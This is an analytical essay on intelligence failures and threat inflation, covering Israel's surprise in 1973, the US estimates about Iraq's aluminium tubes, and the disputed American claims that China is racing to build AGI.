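Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not start a war until it had long-range aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the conception". It rested on good secret sources, including Ashraf Marwan, an aide to the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, and for a time it described Egyptian policy accurately. But in October 1972 Sadat told his commanders to prepare to fight with the weapons they had. He now wanted only to seize a strip of land across the Suez Canal, under cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and force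 a negotiation. Israeli officers, who thought governments started wars when they expected to win on the battlefield, did not revise their assumption.

A false alarm in the spring of 1973 strengthened the Israeli belief that Egypt would probably not attack. Sadat talked of war and Egyptian troops moved, so David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, ordered costly precautions. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought an attack was unlikely. No attack came, and Zeira's reputation rose.

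Israel received better warnings that autumn. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces were in position to attack. When Egypt massed troops along the canal, Israeli military intelligence thought they were there for an exercise. A junior officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the exercise might be a cover for war, but his superior did not pass the report on. On the night of 4 October the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. The next day, Zeira's department described the threatening Egyptian deployment at length but still concluded that war was unlikely, because it believed Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces. Early on 6 October Marwan warned that war would begin that day. Israel started calling up its reserves only hours before the attack.

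Some of these warnings were much stronger evidence of war than others. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. If a troop build-up is 1.5 times as likely before a war as before an exercise, it raises her estimate only to 7 per cent. If an evacuation of Soviet families is 25 times as likely before a war as before an exercise, it then raises her estimate to 66 per cent. She could start by trusting the official assumption and still have good reason to mobilise on 5 October.

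The Agranat Commission, an inquiry led by the president of Israel's Supreme Court, published its first findings in April 1974. It concluded that military intelligence had received plenty of warning but misread it because senior officers clung to the conception without checking whether it still held. It also criticised Zeira for promising commanders, without good grounds, that they would have enough notice of any war. The commission recommended removing Zeira, Elazar and several other officers, but did not hold Meir or her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, directly responsible. Because military intelligence had a near monopoly on national estimates, the commission also wanted stronger research staffs elsewhere in government.

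Later writers mostly accept this account of the evidence. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, argues that Israel had ample signs of an attack but gave them less weight than its preconception. INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute, groups 1973 with the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the Chinese attack in Korea, where the victims also had reliable warnings and misread them.

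### Why the officers held on to it

Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski (2003), in *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure*, trace the surprise to a strong need for a settled answer among some officers, including Zeira and Yona Bandman, who led the Egyptian section. This need differs from a directional goal because a person who has it wants a firm conclusion and does not much mind which, so she tends to keep the one she already holds. Zeira and Bandman both disliked long discussions, and Bandman resisted changes to his drafts. Zeira reportedly said that officers who had expected war in the spring should not expect promotion. If so, his subordinates had a career reason to rate war unlikely, even if Zeira himself wanted only certainty.

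Other accounts give more weight to Egyptian deception. Egypt disguised its preparations as an exercise, after calling up and releasing reservists several times that year. *Israel's Foreign Policy and its Intelligence Failure in 1973* lists secrecy, deception and Israeli confidence after the 1967 victory among the usual explanations, but reports that Bar-Joseph's evidence counts against them. Deception can explain why the build-up on the canal looked harmless, but it explains less well why analysts discounted the Soviet airlift, which Israel detected.

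Ordinary error explains more than personality does. The conception had been right before, the last alarm had been false, and people tend to fit new reports into what they already believe, as Jervis had proposed five years earlier. Making this mistake did not require a particular personality, which may be why many officials outside military intelligence also accepted the conception.

However, ordinary error does not fully explain why Zeira passed up a chance to test the assumption. Israel had secretly installed listening devices in Egypt, and Bar-Joseph argues that Zeira refused to use them for most of the final week while letting his superiors think they were working. Elazar and Dayan were then reassured when they heard nothing from the devices. In a later book, reviewed in INSS's *Sudden Attack*, Bar-Joseph argues that warning failures often begin with conscious acts by intelligence chiefs.

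A weakness of the psychological evidence is that nobody measured these officers' need for closure in 1973. Scholars infer it from testimony and recollections, knowing that war broke out. If it hadn't, they might have seen the same habits as decisiveness. The explanation still matters in practice, because it casts doubt on whether reorganising agencies will prevent such failures. Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott, who later extended it to political leaders, have these doubts, and the reviewers in a roundtable at ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, share them.

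### Iraq's aluminium tubes

American intelligence had made the opposite mistake about Iraq before 2002. In November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered a much larger secret programme than they had imagined. Kaufmann thinks the earlier estimates were basically accurate, since inspectors' findings suggest that Iraq might have produced a weapon by about 1996. But the analysts felt that Iraq had fooled them, and according to the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed, this influenced their judgments from then on.

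UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998. By the end of 2000, US intelligence agencies had no firm evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In March 2001 they learned that it was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were meant to be rotors for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Experts at the Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely meant for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

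Most of the facts needed to settle the matter were available. The table compares how the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency interpreted them with what the WMD Commission says analysts knew or could have found out.

| Evidence | CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency reading | What analysts knew or could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| Strong aluminium alloy | Suggested centrifuges | Iraq had declared in 1996 that it used the alloy in its rockets |
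| Size and wall thickness | Similar to old centrifuge designs | Identical to Iraq's rocket tubes |
| Strict manufacturing tolerances | Too strict for rockets | Less strict than Iraq had used for centrifuges |
| Price of up to $17.50 per tube | A sign of high priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less exact version |
| Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets | A cover story | Iraq had used identical tubes in rockets for years |

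Army rocket specialists reassured the CIA by judging the tubes a poor choice for rockets. They did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

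The CIA showed a similar habit in January 2003, when its contractors spun the tubes to test whether they could survive the speeds a centrifuge needs. At first the tubes seemed too weak. The CIA questioned the method, the contractors supplied corrected data, and the agency accepted the new result. Checking a surprising result is reasonable, but the CIA had declined to check the simpler evidence that might have counted against its theory.

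All the agencies agreed that the aluminum tubes could work in centrifuges. But Energy Department experts calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made with these tubes to produce one bomb a year, and that its prototype from before the Gulf War had been four to five times as effective. The tubes also exactly matched those in a rocket Iraq was known to make, which was much stronger evidence of their purpose than their possible use in centrifuges. Analysts who thought Iraq had chosen the rocket's dimensions as a disguise could treat even this match as evidence for centrifuges, so almost nothing could prove them wrong.

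### The October 2002 estimate

The agencies gave their joint view in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate. According to the declassified text in FAS's *Key Judgments* (2002), most agencies thought the tubes were part of "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009. The Energy Department disagreed about the tubes but accepted that the programme was under way. It based this judgment on other purchases, the movements of Iraqi scientists and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, some of which later turned out to come from forged documents.

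Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the main nuclear conclusion. It accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and added that Iraq was ordering too many, and taking too little care to hide the purchases, for a nuclear programme. The bureau believed that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons and that Iraq might have a full programme, but it found the evidence inadequate and refused to predict when Iraq would have a weapon. It had no better access to Saddam than the other agencies, but its judgment stayed closer to the evidence.

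After the invasion in March 2003, American inspectors from the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons capability after 1991. They found no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones. The tubes were for rockets, and their specifications were strict partly because engineers feared the demanding official in charge of military industry and wanted to look effective. The inspectors noted some unresolved details, such as Iraq's acceptance of cruder home-made tubes while it was still ordering exact ones abroad. They also confirmed that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit and found signs that Saddam hoped to resume nuclear work once sanctions ended.

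### Error or pressure

The WMD Commission blamed poor analysis and scarce intelligence, and found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the agencies. Every analyst it asked denied altering a judgment for political reasons. These denials are weak evidence because Kunda's work suggests that people do not notice how a preference affects their reasoning. The commission also had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence.

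The timing is better evidence for the commission's conclusion. The CIA adopted its theory about the tubes in 2001, more than a year before the administration began its public campaign for war. The agencies also doubted that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, although senior officials badly wanted evidence of it. If pressure alone had determined the estimates, the agencies would probably have given way on al-Qaeda as well.

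In FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner argues that policymakers pressured intelligence analysts over Iraq. Until mid-2002, by his account, analysts suspected that Iraq had kept some weapons but admitted how little they knew. Policymakers then began asking the same questions repeatedly, which showed analysts what answers they wanted. Such questioning is subtler than bullying and resembles the retesting in the saliva experiment. Earlier estimates had never put Iraq's chemical stockpile above 100 tons, but the October estimate put it at 100 to 500 tons. Rovner found no new information behind the higher figure, which came from the size of the stockpile before the Gulf War. The October estimate was also the first to state definitely that Iraq had biological weapons.

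Pressure therefore does little to explain how the tubes error began, but it better explains why the agencies became more certain in 2002. It may also help explain why they did not reconsider after UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November and found no sign of a revived weapons programme. Rovner thinks the agencies were reluctant to admit that their published estimates were wrong. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, suspects instead that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers knew war was coming whatever they wrote, and essentially stopped doing serious and unbiased work.

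Jervis also warns that inquiries judge methods partly by results. If Saddam had been hiding active programmes, few people would have cared that analysts were overconfident. Jervis notes that British and American agencies made very similar mistakes, which counts against explanations based only on Washington's politics. But Rovner finds that British leaders also put pressure on their agencies, so the comparison cannot rule out political pressure as a cause.

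### How the public case succeeded

Kaufmann asks why Americans believed a public case even stronger than the secret one. In October 2002 the CIA released a public paper based on the secret estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the two texts and found that the public paper left out phrases such as "we assess" and the Energy and State Department dissents on the aluminum tubes. By Kaufmann's count, the administration kept 40 caveats or dissents secret.

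Control of secret information was one of several advantages Kaufmann describes. The president also had more authority on foreign policy than outside critics did, the press and the opposition did little to challenge him, and the attacks of September 2001 had made people less sceptical.

The administration also shifted the debate to whether Saddam would attack Americans directly or give weapons to terrorists. Before 2002, most experts had considered Iraq a danger to its neighbours that the United States could contain. People who had favoured containing that regional threat could support a war over the possible terrorist threat without abandoning their earlier view. The intelligence agencies thought Iraq was not attacking the United States for fear of provoking a war. Public support for an invasion nonetheless rose from about 50 per cent in August 2002 to 66 per cent the following March.

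Kaufmann goes too far in concluding that the errors did not come from the intelligence agencies. In 2004 he thought CIA analysts had rejected the centrifuge theory, but the WMD Commission later showed that they were its leading advocates. His account of the public debate is also open to dispute. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) argues that neither presidential power nor fear after September 2001 explains why the debate failed, and emphasises the silencing of opponents who had once been the majority.

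In a chapter for the Cato Institute, Benjamin Friedman treats Iraq as part of a recurring American pattern. He argues that safety makes a country more prone to alarm. The United States is so rich and secure that even a failed war costs most citizens little more than slightly higher taxes or debt. As in Snyder's theory, the groups that gain from alarm therefore meet little organised opposition. Here those groups are the armed services, contractors and members of Congress with local bases. Presidents have limited time to fight the agencies, so they tend to repeat the agencies' warnings.

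This plausibly explains why American debate tends towards alarm, but it fits the 2002 estimate only loosely. Friedman expects the CIA to be more accurate than military intelligence because accuracy is its mission, although he thinks it sometimes adjusts its judgments towards the services' views. In 2002, however, the CIA championed the worst error about the tubes, while the Air Force dissented from a different alarming claim, arguing that Iraq's small new drone was mainly for reconnaissance, not for spreading germs or chemicals.

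### When motive favours a low estimate

A theory that predicts only threat inflation cannot explain 1973, when Israeli analysts underestimated the threat of an Egyptian attack. It also has trouble explaining why American agencies underestimated the breadth of Iraq's nuclear programme in 1990 but wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had revived it. Analysts in both countries seem to have overcorrected for their last mistake. The Israelis discounted signs of war because they had just seen a false alarm. The Americans remembered that Iraq had hidden a programme before, so they read signs of innocence as concealment.

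Motives can also favour a low estimate, often because responding to a high one would be damaging for the people who have to order the response. Full mobilisation took many Israelis away from their jobs. An election was also due at the end of October 1973, and the governing party was campaigning on the calm along the canal, so a warning of war would have been very unwelcome. There is little direct evidence that this influenced Zeira's estimate, though, and everyone involved had an even stronger interest in avoiding a surprise attack.

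A threat may also discredit a policy or a reputation. Israel could more comfortably hold Sinai without making concessions if Egypt was unable to fight, and Zeira had staked his reputation on the view that Egypt would not fight. Dyson and Pressman argue that people may also play down dangers they feel unable to remove.

According to the Cato Institute chapter, agencies are also slow to promote threats that would force them to change how they work. A coast guard might say little about terrorism if fighting it would take crews away from harbour patrols. A president who wants to cut military spending, end a war or move money to a newer threat has reason to describe an existing enemy as less dangerous. But a missed threat need not have a motive behind it. The West's failure to see the Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, owed much to Soviet secrecy.

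A leader who wants a war has reason to exaggerate the enemy's threat and play down the dangers of the war. The Bush administration overstated Iraq's weapons and predicted that the occupation would be short and cheap. American and British intelligence agencies had warned that Iraq would be very hard to govern after Saddam, but Jervis finds that these warnings did not affect the people making the decisions in either country.

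## American claims that China is racing to build AGI

Since about 2017, American companies and officials have warned that China is racing the United States to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. By this they could mean that Chinese companies want to build AGI, that the Chinese government wants a world-leading AI industry, or that the government is running a national project to get AGI first and dominate other countries with it. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises people who ask whether China takes AGI seriously to decide first what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China". The term "AGI" is so fashionable in China that Shanghai has an "AGI Bar".

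There is good evidence that Chinese companies aim to build AGI and that the government wants to lead in AI. The evidence for a national AGI project is much weaker, although the best-known American claims assume or at least imply that one exists.

### Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project"

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Beginning in 2017, he repeatedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in The New Yorker in April 2026, in an investigation titled *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*

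Landymore reports in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* that when officials asked Altman for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. Landymore's account of the investigation includes no response from Altman to the allegation.

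If the report is accurate, Altman inflated the threat, because he stated as fact something far beyond the evidence he offered. Whether he lied is less certain. Landymore writes that the official thought Altman had "made it all up", but the official's quoted words describe only how Altman used the claim, and people can make a sales pitch out of something they believe. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Altman may have heard an exaggerated version of this plan and accepted it too readily because it helped OpenAI, which would be motivated bias. If he knew he had no good reason to believe in the project, it was strategic exaggeration.

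Another episode in the investigation makes strategic exaggeration more plausible. In 2017 Greg Brockman, Altman's second-in-command, proposed playing world powers such as China and Russia off against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, called the idea a prisoner's dilemma that "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". OpenAI dropped it after some employees threatened to quit. The company's leaders were already thinking about how rivalry between states could bring in money, although the plan does not show what Altman believed about China.

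The judgment that Altman's claim about China was a sales pitch comes from one unnamed official, who was not a competitor. Some of the investigation's other sources had interests of their own. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the investigation drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei, who left to found the rival company Anthropic.

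### The commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also invoked the Manhattan Project. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommends that Congress fund a similar programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project's supplies a priority rating.

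The commission's chapter cites an estimate of more than $150 billion in state-led Chinese investment in semiconductors since 2014, and describes a new fund worth another $47.5 billion. It also reports that after a Google program beat China's best Go player in 2017, Chinese commentators called the defeat a "Sputnik moment". But the chapter finds that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and judges that China was unlikely to catch up on its own in mass-producing high-end AI chips, at least with current technology.

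This evidence shows that the Chinese government wanted a strong AI industry that did not depend on foreign suppliers, but not that it was trying to build AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reports that the commission's 793-page annual report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States build it. Yet commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the American military. He did not reply when Lovely asked for comment.

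Two other commissioners explained their reasoning to Axios (2025) in February 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans with a powerful model. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the AGI programme, said the United States should always expect to be surprised by how advanced China is. He did not want to wait for intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than they had thought. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, worried more about complacency while China "surged ahead" than about weak regulation. In May, The Washington Times (2025) quoted Kuiken as saying of the Chinese, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain". He said Americans should always assume this.

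Someone who always assumes that China's best work is hidden cannot learn anything from a search that finds nothing. The CIA was in a similar position when it treated Iraq's innocent explanation for the aluminium tubes as a cover story. DeepSeek was a real surprise, and planning for surprises is sensible, but its success was evidence of what a Chinese company could do, not of what the Chinese government intended.

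The recommendation does not strictly depend on Helberg's claim. Kuiken said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government, and that preference could justify a programme even if China had not started one, but it would be a weaker argument for hurrying. In a comment reproduced by Obsolete, the writer Gwern argues that a country racing alone could easily win but would still have to decide what to do with its lead. Other countries would soon try to copy AGI once they knew it was possible. Gwern doubts that advocates of a race have a plan for the year or two in which the United States would have AGI and China would not.

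Lovely also lists technical mistakes in the report, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. The commission defines AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people and also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so it is unclear what the programme would have to achieve. These mistakes are embarrassing, but they provide little evidence about Chinese intentions.

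His comparison with the missile gap is only partly fair. The missile forecasts put the Soviet Union ahead, whereas the commission acknowledged that the United States led in AI. But the missile estimates at least included evidence about what Soviet leaders wanted and recorded dissents, while the commission offered little of either on Chinese plans for AGI.

### Who promoted the race account

Other people had been making similar claims for years. *When the chips are down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the idea of an AI race with China. Liu's Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, draws heavily on the paper and follows the idea from 2017, when American defence circles noticed the State Council's plan. Technology companies, defence contractors and investors then used the idea to support many different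 policies.

| Speaker | Warning about China | Policy sought |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook, 2018 | Restrictions would leave America behind Chinese competitors | Fewer limits on areas such as facial recognition |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | China's progress "should concern all Americans" | More research money, five times the Pentagon's AI spending, tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
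| Palantir and Scale AI, early 2020s | The country that adopts military AI fastest will win | A bigger Pentagon AI budget |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | A safety-testing law would let China take the lead | Defeat of California's bill, SB 1047 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Authoritarian Chinese AI could prevail | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
| American Edge Project, 2025 | Differing state laws would let China surge ahead | Fewer state AI laws |

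Most of these speakers stood to gain from such claims. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the 2021 commission, whose members included many industry insiders. Meta, Facebook's parent company, funds the American Edge Project. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay warning that "the free world's very survival" depended on beating China to AGI. He soon started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

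People also used the same warning to support opposite policies. Under President Biden, advisers who thought AGI might arrive soon wanted to keep advanced chips from China, as did Amodei. Under President Trump, officials such as David Sacks argued that America would win by spreading its technology as widely as possible, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, called export controls "misguided". If people can use a warning to support whatever policy they already prefer, it is probably not why they prefer that policy. The warning may still be true, since people can agree that a rival is dangerous and disagree about how to respond.

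The paper's authors have commitments too. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that gives money to reduce catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Transformer discloses this funding. It also discloses that the foundation funded two research organisations that Liu identifies as influential in Biden's policy, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Liu's article therefore criticises several groups that its publisher's funder has supported. It also argues for American cooperation with China on AI safety, which is easier to defend if there is no race. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already called the strongest version of the race account a "dangerous fiction". These views could have affected which examples the authors chose, but most of the statements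 they collected are public and easy to check.

A harder problem is that the article mainly describes people who promoted the race account. Showing that money shaped their beliefs would also require knowing what similar people with nothing to gain believed. Politicians in both parties accept the account, for example. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators from a May 2025 hearing, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, on the need to beat China.

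#### China as an argument against regulation

At that hearing, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that talk of an arms race has led Americans to give up domestic rules. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Ryan Hass observes that the Trump administration often cites the race to explain its drive to produce more energy and limit regulation of AI companies. The lobbying has also grown. In August 2025, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that has raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it says would help China to "gain global AI superiority".

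The argument requires both a Chinese competitor and a rule that delays American companies by more time than they can spare. A campaign slogan about China taking the lead doesn't include an estimate of that delay. Suppose the leading American company is six months ahead, and a safety law delays each model's release by one month. If the company can work on its next model during the tests, every release is a month late and the lead shrinks to five months and stays there. If each test stops all other work, the delays add up and the lead disappears after six models. SB 1047 would have required tests before release, which is closer to the first case, although compliance would also have taken staff and money.

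The argument also tends to leave out Chinese regulation. In 2018 Zuckerberg contrasted American rules with those facing Chinese competitors. But according to the commission's own chapter, China's internet regulator had registered 487 algorithms by August 2024. Lovely quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment: "Beijing is leading the way in AI regulation". Chinese rules may be lighter in the ways that matter for AGI, but an American company should compare the rules it faces with those rules rather than assume China has none.

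### What China appears to want

Chinese policy documents mostly describe AI as a tool for the economy. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive national plan for AI, aims to spread applications across industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which doesn't commit the government to any particular approach. China's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the state newspaper People's Daily.

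Even the few references to AGI may mean something less dramatic, because the usual Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Personal Learnings, which reproduces an analysis from the High Capacity newsletter, argues that official texts generally use the term in this broader sense. It adds that Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic technology" at a special Politburo meeting in 2025 but did not mention AGI.

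Spending also suggests that China is not racing to build AGI. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Liu also finds no concerted move by the government to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably need. China has been building a national computing network since 2021, but its purpose is to make computing available to more users across the country. Low spending is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because Chinese companies have less capital and fewer advanced chips and may be spending less than they would like.

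Some evidence does support the claim that China is racing to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the race account largely a fiction, but it also cites a Bank of China investment plan worth 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) and a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. The Chinese government has run secret national projects before, including the one that produced its first atomic bomb in 1964.

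Most of this evidence fits a race to build AGI, but it also fits a government that wants a strong industry. A bank can lend to robot makers without any plan to build AGI, and a country may restrict travel to protect ordinary trade secrets or to keep its citizens from being arrested. The companies' statements are better evidence, but only of their own aims. In April 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, and concluded that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. The believer's best point was that DeepSeek had brought high-level meetings and new money to Chinese AI, but ChinaTalk found no sign that this had become a project to build AGI.

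Official silence about AGI is also weaker evidence against a secret national project than the lack of centralised computing. An analyst might start by putting the chance of such a project at 50 per cent. A government hiding one would probably leave it out of published plans, so silence might be 80 per cent likely with a project and 95 per cent likely without one. Reading the plans would then lower her estimate only to 46 per cent. Giant data centres are harder to hide, so the chance of seeing no centralised computing might be 25 per cent with a project and 95 per cent without one. That evidence would then lower her estimate to 18 per cent. These probabilities are invented, and someone who thinks China could hide its computers more easily should end with a higher figure. But that disagreement would be about data centres and power supplies, which analysts can investigate, rather than about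 hidden ambitions.

#### New evidence from late 2026

Xi gave his biggest speech on AI so far at the World AI Conference in July 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*. He committed China to open source, meaning developers publish their models for others to use and modify. A government that expected AGI to give it lasting dominance would have good reason to keep its best models secret, so published models are a fairly credible sign that China is not racing for that dominance. A promise to keep publishing is a much weaker sign, because China could break it later. Openness also helps Chinese companies win users abroad, so they might choose it for commercial reasons.

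ChinaTalk's analysts questioned whether the commitment would last. They discussed possibilities from leaving the companies alone to nationalising them. They also noted that Xi had mentioned the debates of 81 BC between Chinese officials and scholars over state monopolies on salt and iron. This suggests that Xi is thinking about how far the state should control AI, though his view can't be inferred from the reference.

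*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". This judgment covers only China's public statements and actions. The paper notes that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have no equivalent so far. It also cites an October 2025 report that people in China were beginning to talk about superintelligence. China's aims could therefore change, and talk of a race might help change them.

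### How the claims could be wrong

Some Americans may have made an honest mistake. China's leaders debate in private and can redirect a lot of money quickly, so a careful analyst could give some weight to the possibility of a hidden AGI project and still be wrong.

Mirror imaging is also a likely cause. Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley believe that AGI will come soon from training ever larger models, and that the first country to build it will gain a lasting advantage. If they assume that Chinese leaders believe this too, they will expect China to race. But several prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, the country's only Turing Award winner, think that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. Lovely's article includes Gwern's summary of a 2024 report by Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West. After meeting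 investors, researchers and officials in China, Hsu said that they had no interest in an AI arms race and expected to copy any American breakthrough within a few years and make more money from it. This account is second-hand and predates DeepSeek's success, but it went against Hsu's usual view.

Americans may also see China as more unified than it is, which would be an unmotivated bias, like mirror imaging. Jervis found that governments mistake a rival's disorganised actions for a single plan. In the same way, Americans may mistake an ambition announced by DeepSeek's founder for a decision by the Chinese state.

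Companies that want contracts or lighter regulation also have a motive to claim that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues compare them to the groups in Snyder's theory, which exaggerated foreign threats because they had inside information and a narrow interest in the response. The companies do have such an interest, but the comparison is weaker on information. Mulliner had at least learned about Krupp's expansion from German machine makers. American AI companies' expertise in AI gives them no special knowledge of what the Politburo intends.

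Zuckerberg's case comes closest to the laboratory test of reversing someone's interests. In 2016, when Facebook was trying to win favour with the Chinese government, he went for a well-publicised jog around Tiananmen Square. Two years later, when the Senate was considering new rules for his company, he warned of a threat from Chinese technology firms. His message changed along with his interests, but the evidence had also changed, because China published its national AI plan in 2017.

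Rendall and colleagues think some promoters of the race account probably believe it, while others may be inflating the threat deliberately. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Liu it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it passed. This gives people a reason to exaggerate, but doesn't show who has. There is better evidence that Biden's senior advisers were sincere. Axios reported in January 2025 that they were even blunter about China in background conversations than in public. Officials also choose what to tell reporters on background, so this is weaker evidence than the private letters about the naval scare.

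The critics also have interests. People who want to slow AI development gain if there is no race, because the fear of losing to China is one of the main arguments against slowing down. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could lead to human extinction, so they have a strong reason to hope China is not in one. Paul Triolo, who criticises American policy in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, was a senior vice president for China at Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy for international businesses. Companies that sell to China benefit from a less threatening picture of it. These interests don't make the critics wrong, just as OpenAI's wish for funding doesn't rule out a Chinese AGI project. On the public evidence, they are right that nobody has shown that such a project exists. But they go too far when they treat the whole rivalry as an invention, because China wants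 to lead in AI and its companies want AGI.

### How China reads the United States

Chinese officials often describe American policy as containment, an attempt to hold their country back. In March 2023 the State Council said that global competition and outside "containment" required China to become self-reliant in science and technology more quickly. According to the commission's chapter, Chinese leaders see the international environment as increasingly hostile. The term has also spread in academic writing. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), for example, uses it for policies that make AI development in China more costly and uncertain by restricting access to advanced chips.

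Solid evidence supports this reading. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips in October 2022, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and a Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

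Some in China also benefit from the containment account. Chipmakers such as Huawei gain when the government wants to replace foreign products, and Beijing's city government subsidises companies that buy Chinese AI chips. The Communist Party can use a foreign threat to justify the tighter control over research that Xi has imposed since 2016. Even the participant in Shanghai could gain from blaming Washington, because doing so could explain why safety advocates had made little progress at home.

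China's leaders also have reason to look peaceful. Xi called for more dialogue and cooperation on AI when he met Biden in Peru in November 2024. He may have meant it, but he may also have wanted Washington to relax its export controls. Lovely, who cites the meeting as evidence against the claim that China is racing to build AGI, warns that world leaders tend to exaggerate their willingness to cooperate.

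Chinese observers could easily make the same mistakes about the United States that Americans make about China. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that democracies build a lead in AI and then offer authoritarian countries a choice. They could become democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a much stronger military alliance. An official in Beijing might mistake this for American policy, much as Soviet officers may have misread an article in an American army journal. But Amodei was describing his own hopes. The Trump administration has since allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to explain as part of a single plan to hold the country back.

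## The dispute over selling AI chips to China

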